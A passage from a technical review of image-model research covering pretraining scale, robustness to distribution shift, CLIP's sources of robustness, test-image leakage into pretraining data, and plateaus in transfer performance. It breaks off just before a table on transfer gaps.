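More pretraining images helped on every test set, even with the short schedule. Longer training helped further when there were enough images, but on the small pretraining set it did almost nothing or made results worse. Djolonga and colleagues give 20–30% as the typical reduction from combining more data with longer training, though their charts show 14% to 39% when measures of consistency between video frames are included. The wide network made 8% to 28% fewer errors than a ResNet-50 when both had 13 million images and long training,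 but with 1 million images it was hardly better. A ResNet-50 pretrained on up to 13 million JFT images showed similar reductions, of 10% to 31%.

The synthetic test set SI-Score was built to find out what had improved. It contains 614 objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto 867 plain natural backgrounds, with the size, position and rotation of each object varied separately. With 1.3 million pretraining images, the wide network was 47% as accurate on objects that filled a tenth of the picture as on objects that filled all of it. With 13 million images, it was about 60% as accurate. For upside-down objects, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% of the upright level. The extra data therefore made the network less dependent on how photographers usually frame objects, one of the patterns that benchmark-specific fitting would exploit, but most of the dependence remained.

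The VTAB results agree with the evidence on medical and ecological images. Across the 39 models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer was 0.86 for VTAB's natural tasks, which use everyday photographs. It was 0.54 for the specialised tasks, which use medical and satellite images, and 0.42 for the structured ones, such as counting objects or judging their distance. With only 39 models, many of them closely related, the difference between 0.54 and 0.42 could be chance, but the drop from 0.86 is too large to be.

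None of the shifted test sets predicted success on structured tasks as well as ImageNet accuracy did. When Djolonga and colleagues subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its average robustness score, the difference had a correlation of only 0.12 with transfer performance.

Some researchers conclude that larger models and more data improve transfer and robustness disproportionately, and improve ImageNet accuracy only marginally. Whether that is true depends on how the gains are measured. In the Big Transfer experiments, pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet added more points on VTAB (9.4) than on ImageNet (6.2), but it removed a smaller share of the errors on VTAB (28%) than on ImageNet (33%). Pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k fits the claim better, since it removed 19% of the VTAB errors and 14% of the ImageNet ones.

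### The same gains measured against the line

Taori and colleagues reported a seemingly gloomier result the same year. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that only training on more data helped on several natural shifts, with small and inconsistent gains. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for the ResNet-101 that Sun and colleagues pretrained on JFT. Noisy Student, which also used JFT images, had 1.1, which narrowed its loss on the new photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5.

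Other remedies did worse. Many researchers had trained networks to withstand artificial damage such as noise and blur. These networks did resist such damage, but effective robustness to damaged images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Djolonga and colleagues report the share of errors removed, and moving up the line also removes errors. In the worked example, a network that goes from 80% to 85% on ImageNet and stays exactly on the line cuts its ImageNet-V2 error from 31.4% to 25.8%. This 18% reduction is close to the ones in the table, yet the network's effective robustness is zero. The charts of error reductions do not include ImageNet, so we cannot tell from them how much of each reduction came from moving along the line.

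The way a test set is built also affects how large the gains look. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so weaker networks score close to zero on it. Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 on ImageNet-A. A model can therefore improve greatly on ImageNet-A without being unusually robust. Hard tests like this one probably account for part of the seemingly disproportionate benefit of scale.

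Raw accuracy matters most to someone who needs a classifier for unusual pictures, and large-scale pretraining clearly improves it. Effective robustness is the better measure of whether pretraining taught a network something that a better ImageNet recipe would not have. By that measure, the evidence for JFT in 2020 was weak on ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-R some models with extra training data scored as much as 29.1 points above what their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

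### CLIP and the cost of adapting to ImageNet

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to stand far above the line on many shifts at once. It can classify photographs zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and choosing the best match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compares its best version with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet made five times as many mistakes on seven shifted sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted sets by up to 75%.

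The researchers then fitted a linear probe to CLIP with ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs come from the same source as ImageNet's. The losses were smallest on ImageNet-A (1.9 points) and on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch (2.8), and larger on ObjectNet (3.8) and ImageNet-R (4.7).

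This is some of the clearest evidence that a large, real gain on ImageNet can bring no improvement on other images. The underlying network did not change, so the new classifier must have learned patterns that hold mainly for ImageNet's own photographs and labels. OpenAI's researchers said they could not confidently explain the result, and asked whether the same would happen with full fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later found that it largely does, at least where the fine-tuning data are enough to determine the correct answer.

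CLIP's robustness advantage shrank gradually as its classifier trained on more labelled ImageNet images. With a few images per class, CLIP was still more robust than ordinary networks, but less robust than the zero-shot version with the same ImageNet accuracy. With the full training set, nearly all of the advantage was gone. The published ImageNet scores of models pretrained on JFT usually come from fine-tuning on all 1.28 million images, the setting in which CLIP lost most of its extra robustness.

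CLIP also does poorly on kinds of pictures that are rare in its training data. It got 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while a simple classifier on raw pixels does better. The researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST's digits. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of neural networks and instead gets around it by training on so much data that few test images are unfamiliar.

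### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective.

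Taori and colleagues had already found evidence against the first. They trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and the networks lost accuracy but stayed on the line. Training on more images of the same kind moved a network along the line but not above it.

To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text, as CLIP does, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their class labels. On most shifts, the relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images was roughly the same for both. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

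A second experiment used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from YFCC, a public collection on which CLIP training does produce robust models. The researchers took a network trained on the pictures without their captions and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the captions. The classifier and the CLIP model had similar effective robustness.

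Of more than a hundred combinations of test phrases and class names tested, some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's gained little or nothing. That left the kind of training images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

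The experiments are careful, but their CLIP models reached only 31.5% on ImageNet when trained with the recovered captions and 37.9% with YFCC's, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Captions might matter more for stronger models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question and noted that the effects of dataset size, content, filtering, objective and supervision are hard to separate.

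In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and found that the best source depended on the shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit the greatest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while models from all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet-V2 accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. Training on images from Wikipedia, which is carefully edited, did not necessarily give better results than training on barely filtered images.

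A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between models trained on 15 million from either source alone in robustness. Training on all 30 million raised accuracy, but the model stayed on the same intermediate line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on unlike images. This supports the modest view that a network does well on a given kind of image roughly to the extent that its training data contain images that help with it.

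*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained only on natural photographs with models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, in which an estimated 8% to 14% of the pictures are renditions such as paintings and drawings. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions at every dataset size. A good part of CLIP's success on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch therefore comes from training on such pictures. Training on close lookalikes of the test pictures matters less, as *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found by removing them from the training set.

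### Which line to measure from

Effective robustness has a weakness that matters most for models like CLIP, which were not trained on ImageNet. The line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from ImageNet accuracy is fitted to networks trained on ImageNet. Those networks score higher on ImageNet because they learn patterns that its training and validation images share. A model trained on other data lacks that benefit and scores lower on ImageNet, so the line underestimates its accuracy on shifted images and makes it look more robust.

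In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the baseline was accuracy on a test set made from YFCC.

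They propose predicting shifted accuracy from both scores at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x is accuracy on the first model's kind of data and y is accuracy on the second's. This gives a flat surface instead of a line, and both kinds of model lie close to it. In a similar experiment with small images, networks trained on ImageNet appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness on a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set when the researchers measured from CIFAR-10 alone. Measured from both datasets, they had 0.6. CLIP's apparent gains shrank in the same way.

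YFCC has no class labels, so the researchers made them by matching captions to class names, and errors in that step could distort the comparison. The argument does not depend on those details, and it implies that a model above the ImageNet line may simply specialise in different images. That specialisation helps anyone whose pictures resemble the model's training data, but it does not make the model robust to changes in images generally. Nobody outside Google can run the two-sided test on JFT models, because it needs a test set drawn from JFT.

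### Current models

Newer networks still lose accuracy when the pictures change. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports tests of CLIP models on CounterAnimal, which has photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. The models scored more than 5 points lower with unusual backgrounds, and the background alone could not account for the difference.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much nine ordinary image edits, such as compression and changes of brightness, altered the features of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. They found that the models were generally not robust. A blur imitating frosted glass cut zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks of similar size trained in the same way.

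That last result fits poorly with the view that only data matter, and so does one in *CLIMP* (January 2026). Its CLIP-style model, built on Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2 points above the best transformer in the comparison. The paper argues that design can outweigh the amount of data. A raw average does not show how much of the gain exceeds what ImageNet accuracy would predict, so it is weaker evidence on this point than the comparisons that control for ImageNet accuracy.

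*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) describes a harsh recent test that uses generated pictures. The method starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes changes to the scene, a second language model filters out implausible captions, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The method keeps the picture that is hardest for a ResNet-50 to classify and bases the next changes on it. After three rounds the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup, with a blurred pond behind it and tiny planets circling it.

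Accuracy on image classification fell by about 45%, both for the ResNet-50 and for stronger networks, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Multimodal language models lost about 23% when they answered questions about pictures made in a similar way. These figures overstate how often the models would fail in normal use, because the method searches for failures and because a detector could accept a picture of the wrong dog breed that a person would reject. But pictures chosen to fool one old network also fooled much newer ones, so the networks share weaknesses that a decade of better ImageNet scores has not removed.

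Multimodal models may be less well tested than classifiers on images unlike their benchmarks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that most multimodal benchmarks use everyday photographs and generic questions, and that strong models may do much worse on medical images, charts or photographs with unusual lighting.

For a particular use, the easiest remedy is to predict which pictures a model will get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had shown on a screen or printed out and then photographed again. For each classifier, they ranked the original photographs it had got right by how well it coped with artificially damaged copies, and picked the riskiest 20%. Under mild conditions, defined as those where the classifiers still averaged at least 40% accuracy,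 this fifth contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the undamaged photograph found 58% and 36%. Tests with artificial damage are therefore fairly good for deciding which pictures to check, although Taori and colleagues showed that they are a poor way to decide which model will survive a natural shift.

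## Could the gains come from test images in the pretraining data?

ImageNet's validation photographs came from the web, so a developer who collects hundreds of millions of web pictures will almost certainly collect some of them again. Pretraining data can favour a benchmark in three ways. It may contain copies of the test images, it may contain many other pictures of the same kind, such as sketches of dogs when the test uses sketches of dogs, or its developers may have chosen the images or labels with ImageNet's classes in mind. Only copies amount to training on the test. Similar pictures and deliberate selection can make a network better at recognising objects, though perhaps only in the kinds of picture the benchmark uses.

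### Finding and removing copies

A web copy of a test photograph rarely matches the original pixel for pixel, because people crop, resize and recompress pictures. Perceptual hashing can catch such copies. It reduces each picture to a short code based on its coarse pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same code. *IronViT* (2026) used this method to remove redundant copies from its training images, and dealt with merely similar pictures in a separate step.

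Most teams compare features from a trained network instead. If q holds the features of a test image and c those of a training image, their cosine similarity is

s(q, c) = q · c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

which equals 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. Any pair above a chosen cut-off counts as a copy. Checking 50,000 test images against 300 million others would take 15 trillion comparisons, so software builds an index that finds each picture's nearest neighbours approximately. *Flamingo* (2022) describes a system of this kind at DeepMind, with a network trained to place likely copies close together. Developers can then delete the copies from the training data, or leave the training data alone and drop the affected images from the test.

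A cut-off strict enough to avoid most false alarms can miss many altered copies. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, tested their detector on 5,000 Flickr photographs, both unaltered and after changes such as cropping, rotation and recolouring. With a cut-off of 0.95, the detector found every unaltered copy and raised almost no false alarms, but it caught only 16% of the altered ones. Some of the alterations, such as inverting the colours, were harsher than most web pictures undergo, but counts of leaked images made this way are still probably too low.

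### JFT and the test sets

Sun and colleagues found that JFT-300M contains near-copies of 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (11%) and 1,648 of about 8,000 COCO validation images (about 21%). ImageNet's own training set contains near-copies of 890 ImageNet validation images.

An overlap of 11% could account for the whole 1.7-point gain from pretraining. The pretrained network was wrong on 20.7% of the validation images without a near-copy in JFT, so memorising the right answer to every copied image would have gained it about 0.11 × 20.7 = 2.3 points. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the copied images from the test and scored the networks again. The pretrained network went from 79.2% to 79.3%, and the one trained from scratch stayed at 77.5%. These figures imply that the pretrained network was right on roughly 78% of the copied images, no better than on the rest, so copies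 explain none of the gain from pretraining.

Kolesnikov and colleagues ran the same check on their largest Big Transfer network, after pretraining it on all of JFT-300M.

| Test set | Test images with near-copies in JFT | Accuracy on all test images (%) | Accuracy without the copied images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6,470 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 435 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 491 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
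| Pets | 600 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Flowers | 412 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

They also deleted near-copies of all their test images from JFT, fewer than 50,000 pictures in total, and pretrained the network on what remained. It scored 87.5% on ImageNet, compared with 87.8% for the network that had trained on the copies. Copies therefore contributed at most 0.3 points of a gain of about 6.5, and even that may be chance, since the two scores come from separate pretraining runs.

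The effect is probably small because a test image that also appears in JFT does not carry its ImageNet label there. Ramos and colleagues call this image-only leakage, as opposed to full leakage, in which the label leaks too. A network that has memorised the image still has to learn from other images which of the 1,000 labels applies to it.

Later JFT work routinely removed the copies. Zhai and colleagues deleted 927,000 near-copies of training and test images from JFT-3B before pretraining the network that reached 90.45%. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* also removed copies of its validation and test images. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2022) describes a stricter clean-up of JFT-300M and JFT-4B, which removed copies of images from every part of ImageNet and used a detector that also catches cropped, shifted and resized copies.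 The clean-up was also needed because the paper aimed to fine-tune on ImageNet with a mathematical guarantee of privacy for each image, which would be meaningless if pretraining had already used the image.

Nobody outside Google can repeat these checks, so all the evidence comes from teams reporting on their own models, though two of those teams measured the effect separately and got similar results. Facebook's Instagram data has the same problem. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone can look at the pictures on Instagram but outsiders cannot collect them for research. Mahajan and colleagues did search their Instagram images for copies of test images. They found copies of less than 0.5% of the images in common test sets, according to *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), a later paper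 from the same company. The later team relied on that result and skipped the check, although it had sampled its Instagram images differently.

### Copies in public data

LAION-400M is public, so outsiders can search it. Ramos and colleagues found that 4.64% of ImageNet's test images have identical or near-identical copies there, as do 10.67% of the test images in Open Images, another collection of labelled photographs. They also tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, which correctly classified 67.65% of the 2,281 ImageNet validation images that had copies and 53.54% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 54.18%, so leaving out the copied images lowers its score by 0.64 points.

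Leakage may account for even less than 0.64 points, because pictures that spread across the web may be clearer and more typical than the rest, and so easier to classify. Ramos and colleagues compared the copied images with randomly chosen ones, which does not rule this out. Testing a model that had never trained on the copies would have been a better control.

Copies of test images in ImageNet's own training set lower accuracy instead of raising it because, as Vasudevan and colleagues also found, the training copy usually has a different label. Ramos and colleagues counted 789 identical pairs, and the labels differed in 778 of them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was right on only 30% of those 789 test images, compared with 81% of the rest. It had evidently memorised the training labels, which lowered its overall score by 0.8 points. Because networks memorise single photographs when they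 train on 1.28 million images many times over, the lack of any such effect with JFT is more informative.

The number of copies found also depends heavily on the detector. The 2023 study *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, found copies of only 70 validation images in LAION-400M, whereas Ramos and colleagues found copies of 2,281. Both studies used CLIP features and similar cut-offs, but different CLIP models.

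*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared the images in SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. The share of SLAKE images with an extremely close neighbour among the figures was 19.8% using one network and 4.2% using a larger one. Xu and Wu treat this as evidence that the two collections share sources, rather than a count of copied images.

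### Looking for leaks in a finished model

When the training data are secret, researchers can only look for signs of leakage in how the model behaves. Park, Cai and colleagues tested existing detection methods on open multimodal models that they had deliberately trained on popular benchmarks (*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, 2025). The methods either failed outright or gave inconsistent results. Park and Cai's team then tried a method of their own, which changes the meaning of test items in controlled ways. The contaminated models did badly on the changed versions, which suggests that they had memorised the originals.

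Xu and Wu tried four contamination detectors and found that some failed when they added controls. One that remained useful tests whether a model predicts the benchmark better in its published order than in a shuffled one. Such a difference is hard to explain unless the model trained on the published file.

Developers can avoid this guesswork by checking their data for test images before they train. *FineVision* (2025) introduces an open training set for multimodal models and compares its images with those in 66 public benchmarks. The software and benchmark features are public, so others can repeat the check. These newer studies mostly concern benchmarks made up of questions about images. A leaked item from one of these can include the answer, so a model can gain more from it than from an unlabelled copy of an ImageNet photograph.

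### Pictures closer to the test than ImageNet's own

Deleting copies of test images from the pretraining data leaves similar images, and accuracy is higher on test images that resemble them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings with no close neighbour in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. To test whether similar images cause CLIP's good results on unfamiliar images, they deleted the similar images and trained the model again.

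For each test image t, they found its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set:

s(t) = the largest value of s(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

They then took a 200-million-image version of LAION without redundant pictures and deleted every image whose similarity to t was greater than s(t), so that no test image had a closer match in the LAION data than in ImageNet. They also added ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". They did this for each test set in turn and trained a new CLIP model every time. The table shows the results.

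| Test set | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

Accuracy on the four sets of photographs barely changed. In a repeat of the experiment without ImageNet's training images added, accuracy on the validation set was 62.12% both before and after the deletion. Since the deletion would also have removed nearly all copies of validation images, this result supports the view that the 0.64 points Ramos and colleagues measured mostly reflect easier pictures.

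The losses on drawings and other renditions were larger but account for little of CLIP's lead. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's lead was therefore about 36 points before the most similar images were deleted and 30 points after, so those images accounted for about 15% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images is not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

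The similarity measurements came from a CLIP model, which may overlook resemblances that matter to the network in training. A second, larger CLIP model ranked the images in much the same way, but it could miss the same resemblances.

### Removing a whole style

The bigger weakness is that the deletion left millions of drawings in the data. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed the closest sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs, so the network could still learn what drawings look like.

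Mayilvahanan and a partly different team addressed this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Using these, they found that at least 6.4% of the data from the earlier experiment, more than 11 million images, were still renditions. They then built a set of 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on it.

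This model scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. It did slightly better on photographs, with 39.7% against 37.0%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy rose to 40.8% on renditions and fell by less than a point on photographs. More than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on training on renditions.

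The two papers' conclusions sound opposed, but their results are compatible. CLIP does not need training pictures that closely match the test images, which rules out memorisation as the main explanation, but it does need pictures in the same style. The 2024 experiment is the better test of whether CLIP can handle a kind of image it has never seen, and it shows that CLIP can do so only to a limited extent. Photographs helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

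Neither experiment used JFT. ImageNet's validation images are ordinary web photographs, and JFT contains hundreds of millions of those. If style matters as much for photographs as it does for drawings, a large part of JFT's gain on ImageNet could come from this similarity in style. Researchers can't measure that part by removing all the ordinary web photographs from JFT, because very little would be left to train on.

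### Choosing data with ImageNet in mind

Some developers deliberately make their pretraining data resemble the target task. Mahajan and colleagues built one set of Instagram hashtags from synonyms of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and it helped on ImageNet but hurt on other tasks. Emam and colleagues concluded that matching the pretraining task to the target matters more than collecting images across more classes, which is reasonable advice when the target is known in advance.

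Sun and colleagues found that restricting JFT to ImageNet-like labels made little difference, but they tested this only on object detection in COCO. Matched labels would be most likely to help on ImageNet itself.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of choosing images by appearance by training CLIP on the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet test sets. It reached 62.8% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 62.1% it reached when trained on all 200 million images. Training on a different set of 100 million, made with a general method for removing redundant pictures, gave 52.2%. The gap of 10.6 points probably overstates the benefit of selecting by appearance, because removing so many images as redundant may have removed useful ones. On pictures of digits, which look nothing like ImageNet, accuracy often fell when the researchers deleted the images least like ImageNet.

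The gain is smaller when the alternative is already a good dataset. In the DINOv3 experiments, choosing images that resemble existing datasets added 1.9 points on ImageNet compared with unselected images. Kolesnikov and colleagues compared their network, Big Transfer, with "specialist" models, whose developers used the target task to decide how to pretrain. For Noisy Student, one of these specialists, a network trained on ImageNet labelled 300 million JFT images and a second network learned from those labels, so the second could inherit any quirks in how the first classified images. Noisy Student scored 88.4% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for Big Transfer. Their designs differ, so specialisation may account for only part of the 0.9 points. On Flowers, Big Transfer beat the best specialist by 1.9 points.

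Removing copies does not prevent this kind of advantage. *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training of Small Task-specific Models* (2023) describes a method that searches a large web collection for images resembling those of a chosen task. It discards any image whose similarity to a task image exceeds 0.95, as a possible leak, and keeps close matches below that threshold. This is sensible for a developer with one task to solve, but it becomes a problem when someone cites the resulting score as evidence of general ability.

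## Where do the gains from more pretraining stop?

Pretraining on more images does not keep improving results on every task, even though leaked test images explain little of the gain from JFT. ImageNet accuracy kept rising as Google's networks and datasets grew, but on many other tasks the gains shrank or stopped while accuracy on the pretraining task was still rising.

### More than 4,800 models

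*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compiles the results of more than 4,800 experiments at Google. The models were 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (which replace the transformer's attention with simpler layers) and 249 ResNets, with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k. The paper compares each model's upstream accuracy with its accuracy on 25 downstream tasks, including ImageNet, car models, satellite pictures and slides of colorectal tissue. Most tests used a linear probe with 1 to 25 images per class.

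Other researchers had trained most of these models for their own purposes, often to set records on ImageNet, so Abnar and colleagues could not have chosen the experiments to fit a theory. But for the same reason, few of the models had settings chosen for satellite pictures or tissue slides.

Abnar and colleagues found that as accuracy on the pretraining task (upstream) rose, accuracy on later tasks (downstream) rose too, then flattened. In many pairs of models, the one with much higher upstream accuracy did worse downstream. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found a nearly straight-line relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets among ImageNet-trained networks, after converting both to log odds. Abnar and colleagues' data still curved after the same conversion, and they suspect that the earlier networks covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the curve.

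### Fitting the curve

Models with the same upstream accuracy differed widely downstream, so a curve through all the points would mostly describe average models. Abnar and colleagues fitted their curve to the best ones instead. Suppose one model scores 30% upstream and 80% downstream, and another scores 50% and 90%. Tossing a coin for each image to choose which model answers gives 40% upstream and 85% downstream on average. Changing the odds gives any other point on the line between the two models. The upper edge of all such lines, called the convex hull, gives the best downstream accuracy available at each upstream accuracy.

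They described this edge with a power law:

e_DS = k · (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_DS is the downstream error (one minus accuracy), e_US is the upstream error, and k, α and e_IR are constants fitted separately for each task. If the upstream error falls to zero, the downstream error is still e_IR, so downstream accuracy levels off at 1 − e_IR.

In an invented example with k = 0.4, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.1, raising upstream accuracy from 20% to 40% raises downstream accuracy from 64.4% to 75.6%. Raising upstream accuracy from 80% to 100% raises downstream accuracy only from 88.4% to 90%.

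The floor, e_IR, must depend partly on how well the pretraining suits the task and on how much downstream data there is. It changed with the pretraining dataset, and it usually fell when the classifier had more examples per class. Neither change makes the downstream images less ambiguous, so the floor can't be entirely due to ambiguous images that no model could label correctly.

The height of each plateau is much less certain than its existence. The best models reached only about 50% on the upstream task, so the formula extrapolates from there to 100%. Abnar and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to models below 45% and predicting those between 45% and 50%. The predictions were close, but they covered a much shorter range than the extrapolation. About a fifth of JFT's labels are wrong, so models are unlikely to get near 100% on it anyway. On several tasks, though, accuracy had already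 stopped rising among the models tested, so the evidence for those plateaus doesn't depend on the formula.

Noise in the downstream data can also limit the gains from pretraining. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that vision networks predict brain recordings better after more pretraining, but that the gains shrink. The plateau is higher for brain scans and implanted electrodes than for sensors outside the skull. Those sensors pick up a weaker signal, so their lower plateau may be due more to the recordings than to the networks.

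### Why some tasks level off early

Accuracy levelled off early on the tissue slides and on UC-Merced, a set of aerial photographs sorted by land use. The gains shrank more gradually on car models and on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects.

To find out why, Abnar and colleagues trained classifiers on features from each layer of a network pretrained on JFT. For ImageNet, whose classes resemble JFT's, later layers gave better results. For the tissue slides, the fifth or sixth layer did better than the last, and for the aerial photographs they could remove the top layers without losing accuracy. These tasks seem to need simple features that the lower layers already provide, and to gain little from the finer distinctions that the upper layers learn from JFT. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the early layers of a transformer change little after the first 3% of JFT.

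Abnar and colleagues also trained their own transformers, with 9 million to 324 million parameters, on 2% to 100% of JFT for 7 to 21 passes. For each downstream task, the results fell on a single curve, whether they increased the network's size, the number of images or the number of passes. Upstream accuracy therefore predicted downstream accuracy well, and knowing the network's size or the number of images added little. The prediction error varied by task, from 0.19 for ImageNet to 0.45 for retinal photographs, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

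These experiments show that the plateaus do not come from an odd mixture of model sizes and datasets in the original collection. They do not rule out that other training settings, chosen for satellite pictures, would raise the plateau for those pictures. Abnar and colleagues found one setting that had effects of this kind.

### When a worse upstream score helps

When developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task, they discard its last layer, called the head. Zhai and colleagues noticed that a stronger penalty on large weights in the head can reduce accuracy on JFT but improve it on ImageNet.

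Abnar and colleagues varied the weight decay on the head of a transformer pretrained on JFT and kept it fixed on the other layers. Up to a point, stronger weight decay on the head improved accuracy on both JFT and downstream tasks. Beyond that point, accuracy on JFT fell, but accuracy on several downstream tasks kept rising. Lowering the head's learning rate had a similar effect.

They attribute this to where the network stores what it learns. With a stronger penalty, the weights in the layers just below the head grew larger. Those layers separated the upstream classes more clearly, while the head separated them less clearly. Information seems to have moved from the head into layers that the developer keeps. The benefit was greatest when the downstream classifier had only one example per class.

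The best penalty was different for each downstream task. It was high for tasks whose accuracy closely followed JFT accuracy and low for tasks that had little in common with JFT, since information moved out of the head does not help the latter. Choosing the penalty by JFT accuracy would give a worse network for ImageNet.

### The transfer gap

A formula for language models makes the idea of a floor more precise. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, published by the research group Epoch AI, uses

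L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

where L is the loss on the downstream task (lower is better), p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the number of fine-tuning examples. The term A · p^−α shrinks towards zero as pretraining continues. G, the transfer gap, does not shrink, because it represents what the model cannot learn from the pretraining data however long it trains. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data of both kinds.

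Because f^−β multiplies G, more fine-tuning examples lower the floor, which more pretraining cannot do. Barnett fitted the formula to a 2.8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned from 15 stages of its pretraining. The table shows the fitted gap for each of five datasets and the lowest loss the formula allows with unlimited pretraining.

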